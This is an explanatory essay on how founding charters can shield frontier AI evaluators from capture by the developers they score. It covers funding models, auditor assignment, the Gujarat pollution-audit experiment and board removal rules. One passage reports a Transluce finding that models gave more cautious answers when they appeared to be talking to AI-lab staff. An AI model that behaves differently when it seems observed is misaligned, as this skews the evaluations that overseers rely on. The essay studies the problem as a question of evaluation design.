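# How charters protect AI evaluators from capture by the parties they score

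## What an AI assessment body is and why low scores create opponents

An AI assessment body is an organisation that tests or rates AI systems, or the companies that develop them, and reports a finding, which may be a score, a letter grade, a written opinion or a certificate. Most of the debate about such bodies concerns frontier AI, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. The assessed party is the company, government or other organisation whose system or conduct the body scores. "Evaluator" can mean the body or a person who works for it.

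A charter is the set of founding rules for an AI assessment body. It can be articles of incorporation, bylaws, a trust deed, a statute or a treaty. It sets out who appoints the people in charge, where the money comes from, who may see and publish what, and how any of these rules can change. A policy is weaker, because the body's own managers can usually rewrite it, and a contract covers only one piece of work for one assessed party. These differences matter because a party that gets a low score can lose sales, a licence or its reputation, which gives it a reason to look for whichever rule is easiest to weaken.

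### Who assesses frontier AI in late 2026

Developers still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced all 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards (the documents developers publish alongside new models) to the organisations behind them, and found that 68% were internal. Outside evaluators were few, the same names recurred across developers, and developers funded some of them. The count includes only what evaluators and funders disclose.

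Among the non-profits, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR wrote 12 of them in partnership with developers and the other three, all on Chinese models, without company involvement. It also reviews companies' own risk reports and investigates incidents. The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, rates whole companies. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gives grades from A+ to F and covers matters from risk assessment to public messaging.

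Governments also run their own institutes. The UK AI Security Institute has tested frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and the US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Brundage and colleagues report that the two institutes found safety problems before release, which developers then fixed. An international network of such institutes has published three joint testing exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each institute's role in them. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, while Kenya's institute progressed from annotating data to designing tasks, with no documented part in running a model. Even a national institute can depend on others under the paper's definition of independence, which requires that an evaluator can judge and publish without undue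 influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computing power and access, repeat its tests, and keep going over time.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It relies on outsiders for some of this work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the code of practice accompanying the Act requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. METR also advises the Office on loss-of-control risks under a paid contract.

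Commercial firms have entered the field more recently. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for clients. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consultancy Accenture alongside METR and SecureBio, and announces "employee-like access" for a METR team. This makes the team's members embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes agreements that OpenAI signed in November with four assessors, including Apollo Research and METR.

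These organisations do different jobs under similar names. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for checking whether a claim is true and "evaluation" for measuring the properties of a system or its developer. They use "audit" for a systematic examination of an organisation's records, technology and claims that gives outsiders assurance about them. Few of the assessments they surveyed in December 2025 came close to being audits in this sense. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and participation was voluntary. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that as of September 2026 there was still no standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves.

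### What depends on a finding

Until recently, an assessed party could usually ignore a bad result. Stephen Casper and colleagues, in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports that outside evaluators published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classed 179 of the findings as showing a significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of the problems quietly, so the figure is a better measure of visible accountability than of safety. They also looked for effects on public policy and found only one case of binding action among 211 adverse findings.

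On 29 September 2026 six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord under which an independent external auditor or evaluator checks their safety controls. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, points out that the accord creates no legal duty. In December the six agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, found no deadline for the auditors to finish.

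State laws go further. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys them as of October 2026. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. Connecticut has a pilot scheme for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government designates to assess AI systems. A company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. California has passed laws on the designation and registration of evaluators. A bill before Congress would require licensed IVOs to assess very large developers every six months. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to count in government procurement and in the terms that insurers offer. Each of these makes the consequences of failing more serious, which gives companies that once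 ignored low scores a reason to fight them.

### Capture, bias and manipulation

Capture is a lasting shift of a body's decisions towards the interests of those it judges. The best-known theory of it comes from the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argues that industries as a rule acquire regulation, and that it then works mainly for their benefit. An industry can get things from a government that it can't get from a market, such as subsidies, fixed prices or a bar on new competitors, and in return it gives politicians votes and resources. To test this, Stigler compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be higher where farmers owned many trucks, and lower where trucks competed closely with railways.

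The theory also depends on how many people share the gains and losses. When a rule causes large losses for a few companies and a small gain for each of millions of customers, the companies organise more easily because each has enough at stake to pay for lawyers and lobbyists. A customer has little reason even to learn that the dispute exists, and can leave the effort to others. Mancur Olson had made this argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

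An AI assessment body can offer a certificate that customers, insurers or courts trust, though it seldom has a subsidy or a monopoly to give away. On Stigler's account, established companies might well welcome such a body if its tests suit them and burden newcomers. Companies can begin to influence an assessment body before it exists. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by Miranda Bogen and colleagues, warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Kalkar and colleagues point to a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, with thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They think such definitions let developers set the evaluators' agenda. A threshold for government action need not limit what evaluators report,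 so the bill is better evidence of influence over the agenda than of capture.

Bias is a systematic error in an evaluator's judgement, for or against the assessed party, whether or not anyone caused it on purpose. Krywko describes an August 2026 example from the non-profit laboratory Transluce, whose researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only who the model appeared to be talking to. Models tended to give more cautious answers to someone who seemed to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator who always tests under a lab employee's name would, without cheating, record slightly more caution than the public gets.

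Manipulation is a deliberate act by an interested party that changes a score without changing the quality the score measures. A developer manipulates the result if it trains its model on the test questions, but not if it raises the score by making the model safer. Many small, successful manipulations can lead to capture, but capture can also happen without any, since an assessment body may gradually come to side with the people it works with every day.

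### When influence is worth buying

The incentive fits in one line. For a party that cares only about money, influence is worth buying when

p × L > C

where p is the amount by which a campaign raises the chance of escaping the loss, L is the loss, and C is what the campaign costs.

Suppose an AI assessment body has a budget of $20 million a year and a pass mark of 50. It gives Company A a score of 38, and the failure will cost the company $400 million. A campaign with a 5% chance of reversing the result is then worth 0.05 × $400 million, or $20 million, to Company A. The company could sensibly spend as much as the body's entire annual budget on a campaign that would probably fail.

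Suppose that the low score, if it stands, spares 40 million users $20 worth of harm each. Their total gain is $800 million, twice the company's loss. But no user will spend more than $20 to defend the score, and most will spend nothing.

A charter can change two of the three quantities, the campaign's chance of success and its cost. Rules that cut the chance of success from 5% to 1% reduce the campaign's value to $4 million. A $50 million fine with a one-in-five chance of exposure adds an expected $10 million to Company A's costs. The loss from a low score is harder to reduce, because a finding that costs companies nothing won't change their conduct. Quick retesting also helps. If Company A can improve its system and pass for $60 million, it keeps $340 million of what it stood to lose, and after it passes, a campaign would have no loss left to prevent.

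The formula shows which campaigns a company could afford. It cannot predict whether a company will run one, because nobody knows p in advance and executives also care about the law and their reputations. It also doesn't distinguish honest persuasion from dishonest persuasion. If a faulty test gave Company A a 38 and a sound one would have given it a 55, the company is right to spend heavily on proving it. A good charter keeps the cost of correcting a score with evidence low and makes every other way of changing it expensive.

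Parties other than the scored company also have a stake in the score. If half of Company A's lost sales would go to Company B, then B stands to gain $200 million from A's failure, and a campaign that raises the low score's chance of surviving by 5 percentage points is worth $10 million to B. Rivals can also be evaluators, as when OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each other's systems. A government may want a national champion to pass or a troublesome company to fail, and governments also fund evaluators and decide which ones to recognize. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing evaluators too close to the top AI companies. Donors have views as well, and *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that the funding it mapped came from a small set of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources,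 more concentrated than chance would produce.

Evaluators can also be unfair without outside pressure. Curi reports that some critics object to their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI, while others object to their friendships inside the companies. A shared outlook could bias findings for or against the companies. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the assessed companies' industry association, observes that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that without technical standards assessors design their studies inconsistently. A company that scores 38 might reasonably ask what it would have scored under another design.

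Companies can put pressure on an evaluator without campaigning against it. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that this had affected the design of the exercise and some of its judgement calls, such as how readily it contested redactions. METR takes no money from these companies, so this unusually candid admission suggests that a ban on company funding leaves evaluators open to a good deal of other pressure.

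### The routes of pressure and what existing rules cover

An interested party can reach a score in seven main ways:

- Money: it pays the evaluator, or threatens to stop.
- Staff: it gets friendly people appointed, or critics removed or hired away.
- Access: it withholds systems, documents, time or permission to publish.
- The scoring method: it lobbies for easier criteria or trains its system to the test.
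- Law and state power: it sues, or persuades a government to act against the evaluator.
- Appeals: it contests findings until the body gives in or runs out of money.
- Amendment of the charter: it changes the rules that block the other routes.

No AI assessment body is known to have a charter that covers all seven. The published rules deal mostly with money and staff. METR refuses funding from AI companies and donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free model access. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but Anthropic is itself an assessed party and can revise this criterion.

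Brundage and colleagues found that confidential contracts, written separately for each engagement, usually set the terms of access. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard of December 2025 lists minimum conditions for an independent evaluation, but it does not establish or govern an assessment body. A federal discussion draft would give IVOs protection against lawsuits. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitration authority whose decisions on access disputes would be final and binding, and a separate panel of evaluators to review contested findings. They describe existing adjudication bodies as nascent.

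Protection against amendment is weakest where the state is the evaluator. In 2025 the British and American governments renamed their AI safety institutes and shifted their emphasis, Britain towards security and the United States towards standards and innovation, and neither needed a new law to do it. The European arrangement is harder to change because the Commission's powers over general-purpose models rest on the AI Act, and amending the Act requires the European Parliament and the Council. But those powers belong to a regulator and do not make it harder to amend the internal rules of the private evaluators on which the code of practice relies.

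## Who pays the evaluator and who chooses it

An AI evaluator can get its money from the company it scores, donors, an industry levy, a government budget or an insurer. In each case, somebody can stop paying after a low score. The risk of capture also depends on who chooses the evaluator, because a company that has to pay but can't choose has little to threaten the evaluator with.

### Fees from the assessed party

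The simplest arrangement is for a company to hire and pay its own evaluator, as it hires accountants to audit its books. Funding then grows with demand, and nobody has to persuade donors or taxpayers to contribute. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) points out that developers would typically select and pay their own verifiers under the main American proposals for independent verification organisations (IVOs). A company that gets a low score can hire someone else next time without giving a reason, and the first evaluator loses that income.

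Credit ratings are the best-known failure of this model. A rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors rely on the rating, but the large agencies charge the issuer (the company or bank selling the debt). Before the 2008 financial crisis, as Weil recounts, issuers shopped for an agency that would rate their securities highly, which pushed competing agencies towards leniency.

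Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite two studies that fit this account. One compared two teams' judgements of complex debt securities within a single credit rating agency. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. The other compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

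Issuers still choose and pay the large rating agencies, despite the reforms that followed the crisis. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the agencies that required upfront payment for ratings, so that an agency no longer had to please an issuer to collect its fee. But an agency could still lose the next contract by displeasing the issuer, and that contract is worth more to an agency with a long-standing client. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted the other services that agencies could sell to the companies they rate. The US Senate had voted for a stronger measure, a board that would assign agencies to new structured securities, but the final Act only ordered a study of the idea.

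Supporters of IVOs answer that a government could revoke the licence of any verifier that grades too easily. Weil replies that this would take a public body with the expertise to second-guess technical judgements and the independence to resist powerful companies. A government with such a body would have much less need for private verifiers.

### What an honest low score costs

Suppose that Company A pays the assessment body $2 million for each assessment. After a good score there is a 90% chance that it hires the body again, and after a bad score a 50% chance. If the chance of renewal is r every time, the expected number of future contracts is

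r + r² + r³ + … = r / (1 − r)

An evaluator that always gives good scores can expect 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 more contracts, while one that always gives bad scores can expect 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. If the system deserves a bad score each time, an honest evaluator can expect eight fewer contracts than one that always gives good scores, a loss of $16 million.

A penalty for false scores could in principle outweigh this. But if the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty would have to exceed $160 million for its expected value to exceed $16 million. That is eight times the body's annual budget, and the body would go bankrupt long before paying it. If the most it can lose is $20 million, the chance of detection would have to be above 80%.

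These figures are based on revenue and don't account for interest. If each assessment costs $1.5 million to carry out, the evaluator loses $4 million in profit by being honest, and the penalty needs to be only $40 million. But the calculation covers a single client, and a reputation for strictness may drive away others. The threat costs Company A almost nothing, because it would have to pay somebody for an assessment anyway.

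Random assignment removes an evaluator's incentive to score leniently in order to win more contracts. If an outside authority draws the evaluator by lot from a qualified pool and pays a fixed fee, the evaluator's chance of another contract is the same whether Company A scores 38 or 55. Even a small penalty is then enough to deter leniency, because it doesn't have to outweigh the value of future contracts. A company could still offer the evaluator a bribe or a job, or lobby over who gets into the pool.

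Fixed fees and assignment also protect the company. Company A stands to lose $400 million, so an unscrupulous evaluator could demand a very large fee for a pass. Duflo and colleagues note that an auditor paid a preset price cannot extract extra money from a client in this way.

Defenders of client-paid testing usually argue that evaluators need a good reputation. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American product-safety certifier, has charged manufacturers for decades and is still widely trusted. Weil thinks this works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want the tests to be strict. Frontier AI can harm people who never bought or used it, and their preferences have little effect on the developer's sales.

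### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing who pays and who chooses comes from industrial pollution. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants hired and paid the auditors themselves. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, less than it cost to take the required samples, so some auditors evidently weren't taking them all.

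Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years, 2009 and 2010. The sample was all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 plants in the treatment group and left the other 240 under the existing rules. They made four changes for the treatment group:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
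- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees ($900) from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of these back-checks but not when they would happen.
- In the second year they linked pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

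Late in the second year the colleges also back-checked a sample of control plants and found that audits under the old system were often wrong. Auditors reported that 93% of control plants met the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, and that 73% were just under it, between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings.

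The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, or 23 percentage points. Some audit firms worked for both groups, and they reported pollution more truthfully at plants in the new system than at control plants, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest auditors. It was also incomplete, since auditors still placed 39% of particle readings at plants in the new system just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

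About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group than in the control group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty control plants account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

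The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so plants with moderate violations had less to fear from an accurate report. An AI assessment body could expect a similar pattern if only the worst scores had consequences.

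The experiment can't show which of the four changes caused the effect, because the sample was too small to test them separately and every treatment plant got all four. The bonus may have mattered, since reported pollution at treatment plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the control group, just as the accuracy bonus began. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else might have changed then.

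Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. Back-checks are a weak deterrent if plants can still reward lenient auditors with repeat business, and higher pay without checks gives auditors no added reason to report accurately. Gujarat's old rules support part of this argument. They already required rotation, but the plant still chose the next auditor, so a reputation for leniency still helped auditors win work.

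The package may be harder to apply to AI. More than 30 audit firms took part in each year of the experiment, while frontier AI has few developers and few qualified evaluators, so a lottery would repeatedly pair the same parties. Back-checkers in Gujarat could repeat a measurement at the same pipe, but evaluators don't yet agree on how to measure many AI risks, and a bonus for matching a second evaluator may reward shared mistakes. The trial was also short, at two years, and the researchers warn that auditors and back-checkers might eventually collude. Still, it was a randomised test of an actual reform, whereas most proposals for funding AI evaluators rest on argument and analogy.

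### Philanthropy

When donors pay, Company A can't cancel the evaluator's next contract. But the donors can decline to renew a grant, and they may have their own reasons to like or dislike a score. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support enough evaluators.

Donors can also be close to the parties being evaluated. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that in 2025 the non-profit received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. All of it came as unrestricted donations, and none came from AI developers themselves. The policy bars funding that would give a funder editorial control. Transluce holds no equity in AI developers, discloses relevant funding when it publishes findings about a system,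 and had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy in November 2026.

This is more disclosure than most evaluators offer, and it lets readers judge the risk. In a body with a budget of $20 million, the same percentages would come to $6.4 million from employees of one company and $1.2 million from employees of another. A harsh finding about Anthropic could reduce donations without an organised boycott, because many employees own shares in their company and each could independently decide to give elsewhere. The imbalance might also make rivals suspect that the evaluator favours Anthropic. There is no evidence that the donations have changed a Transluce finding, but the policy does not cap them. The percentages also count only donors employed by a developer when they gave, so they omit gifts from people who had just left.

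METR avoids this problem by refusing such donations, which leaves it with fewer potential donors. But Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that some of the billionaires behind the remaining charities also invest in AI companies.

### Industry levies and a clearinghouse

Under a levy, the industry still funds evaluation, but no company chooses its own evaluator or pays it directly. Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund. They estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, based on spending figures from 2025. The fund, run by an independent non-profit, would select and pay the assessors and rotate them after a set period.

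Company A can cut the evaluator's funding more easily if the levy is voluntary. Suppose three companies contribute $50 million, $20 million and $10 million. If the largest contributor leaves after a low score, the fund loses 62.5% of its income. Tying the levy to spending increases this risk, because the fund then depends most on the companies with the most money to fight a finding. If the law requires payment, a company that wants to cut the funding must either persuade legislators to change the law or refuse to pay and risk a penalty.

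The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) recommends that the US create a federal clearinghouse to oversee AI auditing firms directly. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards and finance the new market through an industry fee. It would also assign auditors to audits, so developers could no longer pick their own. This is closer to the Gujarat design than the other American proposals are, though neutral assignment need not be random.

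The weakness is that the fee is opt-in, so a company that expects to score 38 can stay out, and one that has just scored 38 may leave, unless customers or the law make membership hard to do without. The clearinghouse would also depend on the government. The Federation of American Scientists itself warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced federal agencies' independence and expertise, and proposes that these agencies oversee private auditors instead of doing the technical work themselves. An administration that wanted to help Company A could still press the clearinghouse to assign a gentler auditor or withdraw a strict one's accreditation.

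### A FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. The industry funds it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar standards body for frontier AI. Under his plan, as described in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to release a model in the US. Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA.

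Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding of evaluators to issuer-paid credit ratings. The comparison is only partly fair, because if every company has to use a single body, none can shop around for a better score or opt out. But the industry as a whole could still influence the body, because the companies together would supply its income and might all prefer a lower pass mark.

FINRA guards against capture with a board on which public members outnumber industry members. Nguyen and colleagues report a worry about "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest over time and the board moves away from public priorities. They would therefore separate funding by function. Only neutral, non-industry money would pay for writing the standards that define "safe" and "tested". Industry money would go to shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public-interest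 work would conduct the evaluations. Companies would also commit money and model access together for several years, so that neither "can be quietly withdrawn".

This division is sensible because a company gains more from influencing a standard than from paying for a common set of instruments. But it leaves the standards dependent on donors or governments, and somebody still has to pay the people who run the tests.

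### State budgets

A government can pay evaluators from general taxation, as Britain does for its AI Security Institute. The US telecommunications agency, NTIA (2024), favoured more federal support for independent auditing after commenters warned that companies can capture the auditors they hire.

Under this model the government or legislature can cut the money, usually in the next annual budget. Company A has to lobby for the cut, which takes more effort than declining to renew a contract. But it can be hard to show that a finding led to a cut. Ministers who cut an institute's budget from $20 million to $15 million can call it a general saving. State money therefore works best when the law fixes the amount for several years and gives no minister the power to adjust it after a finding.

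### Insurers

Weil, a fellow of the Institute for Law and AI, argues that insurers should replace IVOs. The law would require AI developers to carry liability insurance, and the insurer would assess the developer or hire an evaluator to do it. An insurer would lose money on claims if it understated the risk and lose clients to competitors if it overstated it. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, without having to judge which models are safe.

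Insurers have set good precedents for paying evaluators, because they stood to lose money if the assessments were wrong. In 1894, fire insurers backed the bureau that became UL because they needed honest assessments of electricity, then a dangerous new technology. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars.

If Company A gets a low score under this model, the insurer can raise the company's premium, demand changes or refuse cover. Company A can't stop the evaluator's pay directly, but it can switch to another insurer, and an insurer may underprice the risk for a while to win customers. In a market with only one or two insurers, an insurer can instead exaggerate the danger to justify a higher premium, because there is too little competition to restrain it.

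Weil concedes that the hardest objection concerns extreme risks. Suppose an insurer has $1 billion in capital and a developer has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $16 trillion in damage, the estimated cost of COVID-19 to the US. The expected damage is $1.6 billion a year. The insurer can't lose more than $1 billion, so its expected loss is only $100,000 a year, and it has little reason to pay for a careful assessment of that risk. Weil would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones and keep public oversight for the largest dangers. Weil also argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as tighter security and containment, are largely the same ones that reduce extreme risks.

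Ordinary AI risks may be hard to price too. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the claimed controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had not developed ways to verify customers' security. This is a serious problem for a plan that relies on insurers for verification, although compulsory cover would give them more power to demand information.

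Insurers can also have ties to developers. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann had invested in the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that combines insurance with audits. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer owned by the frontier developers, which would enforce standards and have members review one another's incidents. Each developer would have good reason to be strict with its rivals, because it would lose money if they were careless. But the developers would also own the insurer that assesses them, and they might agree to go easy on one another about risks they all run.

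### Charter clauses on money and assignment

A charter can reduce the payer's power under any of these models. For the invented body with a budget of $20 million, the clauses might read:

- Funders commit for five years, and no more than a fifth of income comes up for renewal in any year.
- No funder supplies more than 10% of income. The body counts a company, its owners, its employees and its affiliates as one funder.
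- The body keeps a reserve equal to one year's spending, apart from any legal defence fund, and uses it only to replace lost income.
- No fee, bonus, refund or renewal depends on whether a finding is favourable. Fees follow a published schedule, and the payer pays before work begins.
- The body sells no other services to a company it assesses.
- Someone other than the assessed party assigns the evaluator, by lot where enough qualified evaluators exist. The company can object on stated grounds but cannot choose the replacement.

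With staggered commitments, at most $4 million comes up for renewal in the year after an unpopular finding. A funder that wants to leave has to wait until its commitment ends, and the body may find a replacement in the meantime. The agreement should also name the few events, such as proven fraud, that allow early withdrawal, since donors can fairly refuse to support a dishonest evaluator for five years.

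The cap limits the loss from one funder's departure to $2 million a year. In 2025, donations to Transluce from Anthropic employees were more than three times what such a cap would have allowed. The definition of a funder matters as much as the percentage, because under a loose definition a company could avoid the cap by splitting its money among a foundation, a founder and a few executives. The cap should also cover rivals of the assessed party, which may pay for harsh assessments. A 10% cap requires at least ten funders, however, and a new evaluator may have only two or three. A charter could start with a 40% cap and lower it on fixed dates, with the evaluator publishing each funder's actual share every year in the meantime.

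A reserve of $20 million would replace a lost $2 million grant for ten years, or half the body's income for two. A threat to cut funding works best against a body without savings, which may within months have to choose between standing by a finding and meeting its payroll. At $1 million a year, the body would need 20 years to save $20 million, so its founders would have to provide most of the reserve at the start. Some donors will object that the money could pay for more evaluations now.

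The ban on payment for favourable findings should still allow payment for accuracy, as in the second year in Gujarat, if an independent party checks it. The ban on other services is meant to keep evaluators from relying on other income from the companies they score. Koivula and Tlaie recall that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud to keep a valuable client. Without this ban, Company A could pay the evaluator the standard $2 million for its assessment and offer another $10 million in consulting work.

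The lottery that assigns evaluators need not take place every year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which is surely true of a frontier AI developer. A non-renewable three-year term would give the evaluator time to learn the company's systems, and the evaluator couldn't win a second term whatever scores it gave. The company also needs protection, because it can't dismiss an incompetent evaluator. Its right to object should therefore last the whole term, and someone other than the evaluator should decide whether an objection is sound.

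## Appointment, removal and conflicts of interest of assessors

An assessment body with secure funding can still become lenient if friends of the companies it assesses become members, or if members can lose their seats over strict findings. Its charter therefore needs rules on how members join, how they leave and which cases they may decide.

### Filling the seats

Most assessment bodies have two levels. A board hires the director, approves the budget and adopts the scoring method, while assessors test systems and write findings. If board members can't alter an individual score, a company has less reason to court them, though the board still chooses the people who produce the scores.

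The invented body has nine board seats with six-year terms, and three seats fall vacant every two years. Its charter could fill them in these steps:

1. A year before the terms end, the body advertises each seat and the qualifications for it.
2. Outside institutions nominate candidates. A scientific academy, a consumer organisation and an association of developers might each propose three people for one seat.
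3. Each candidate declares jobs, consulting work, investments and close relatives' ties over the past four years, and an ethics officer publishes the declarations.
4. A separate panel, which has nominated nobody, confirms one candidate for each seat or rejects all three with written reasons.
5. If the panel has confirmed nobody by the day the old term ends, a lot drawn among the nominees fills the seat.

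Different institutions nominate and confirm board members, so none can appoint its own candidate alone. Selection by lot prevents lasting vacancies, which a party may accept if it can't get its candidate appointed. From 2017 the United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, and by December 2019 the body had too few members to hear new cases. Some charters instead let a member stay until a successor is appointed, but this gives anyone who favors that member a reason to delay the appointment.

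Reserved seats guarantee that the board has particular knowledge, such as computer security or law. A seat for a developers' nominee brings in someone who knows how the companies work and lets the companies see how the board reasons. That member might vote on general rules but not on findings about a single company. Given the drift that Nguyen and colleagues described, members in seats reserved for the public should renew their declarations every year, and any who take an industry job should lose the seat.

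With staggered terms, an appointer who gains influence can fill at most three seats in any two-year round. Because each member serves a single, non-renewable term, members also don't have to please whoever would decide on reappointment. However, the board regularly loses its most experienced members and, without a workable rule on removal, may have to keep a poor member for six years.

### Removing a member: the Bustani case

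The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects its member states' chemical plants, and those states fund the organisation. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became its first director-general in 1997. In 2000 the member states re-elected him early, for a second term that would run until May 2005.

The United States, which supplied 22% of the budget, began trying to remove Bustani in early 2002. American officials accused him of mismanagement. He said they objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent inspectors there while the US was building a case for war. The US asked Brazil to recall him, lost a no-confidence vote against him in the executive council, and then called a special conference of all the members. On 22 April 2002, 48 states voted to dismiss him, 7 voted against and 43 abstained.

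The convention contained no procedure for dismissing a director-general, so the conference applied its general rule of two-thirds of the votes cast. Abstentions didn't count, so 48 votes out of 55 were easily enough. If the rule had required two-thirds of all 145 members, the US would have needed 97 votes, just over twice what it got.

Bustani took the case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. In July 2003 the tribunal rejected that argument and set the decision aside, reasoning that international officials can't be independent if governments can end their appointments at will. It awarded Bustani his pay for the rest of his term and €50,000 in moral damages.

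By then a successor had held the post for a year. The OPCW paid the €50,000 in damages, of which the American share, at 22%, was about €11,000. The ruling vindicated Bustani but cost the funder that had removed him almost nothing. A company or government in the same position would learn that it can remove a director at little cost.

A charter can close this gap by requiring review before a dismissal takes effect. In the invented body, removing a board member might require listed grounds and six of the other eight votes. An outside arbitrator would then have 60 days to confirm or reject the decision. The member would stay in office until the arbitrator rules, though the arbitrator could suspend someone accused of taking bribes. The grounds should include misconduct, incapacity, a concealed tie and serious incompetence, but never the content of a finding. The list includes incompetence because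 Company A, the assessed party, shouldn't have to wait six years for a better assessor if repeat tests keep showing that the current one gets scores badly wrong.

### Slaughter and federal agencies

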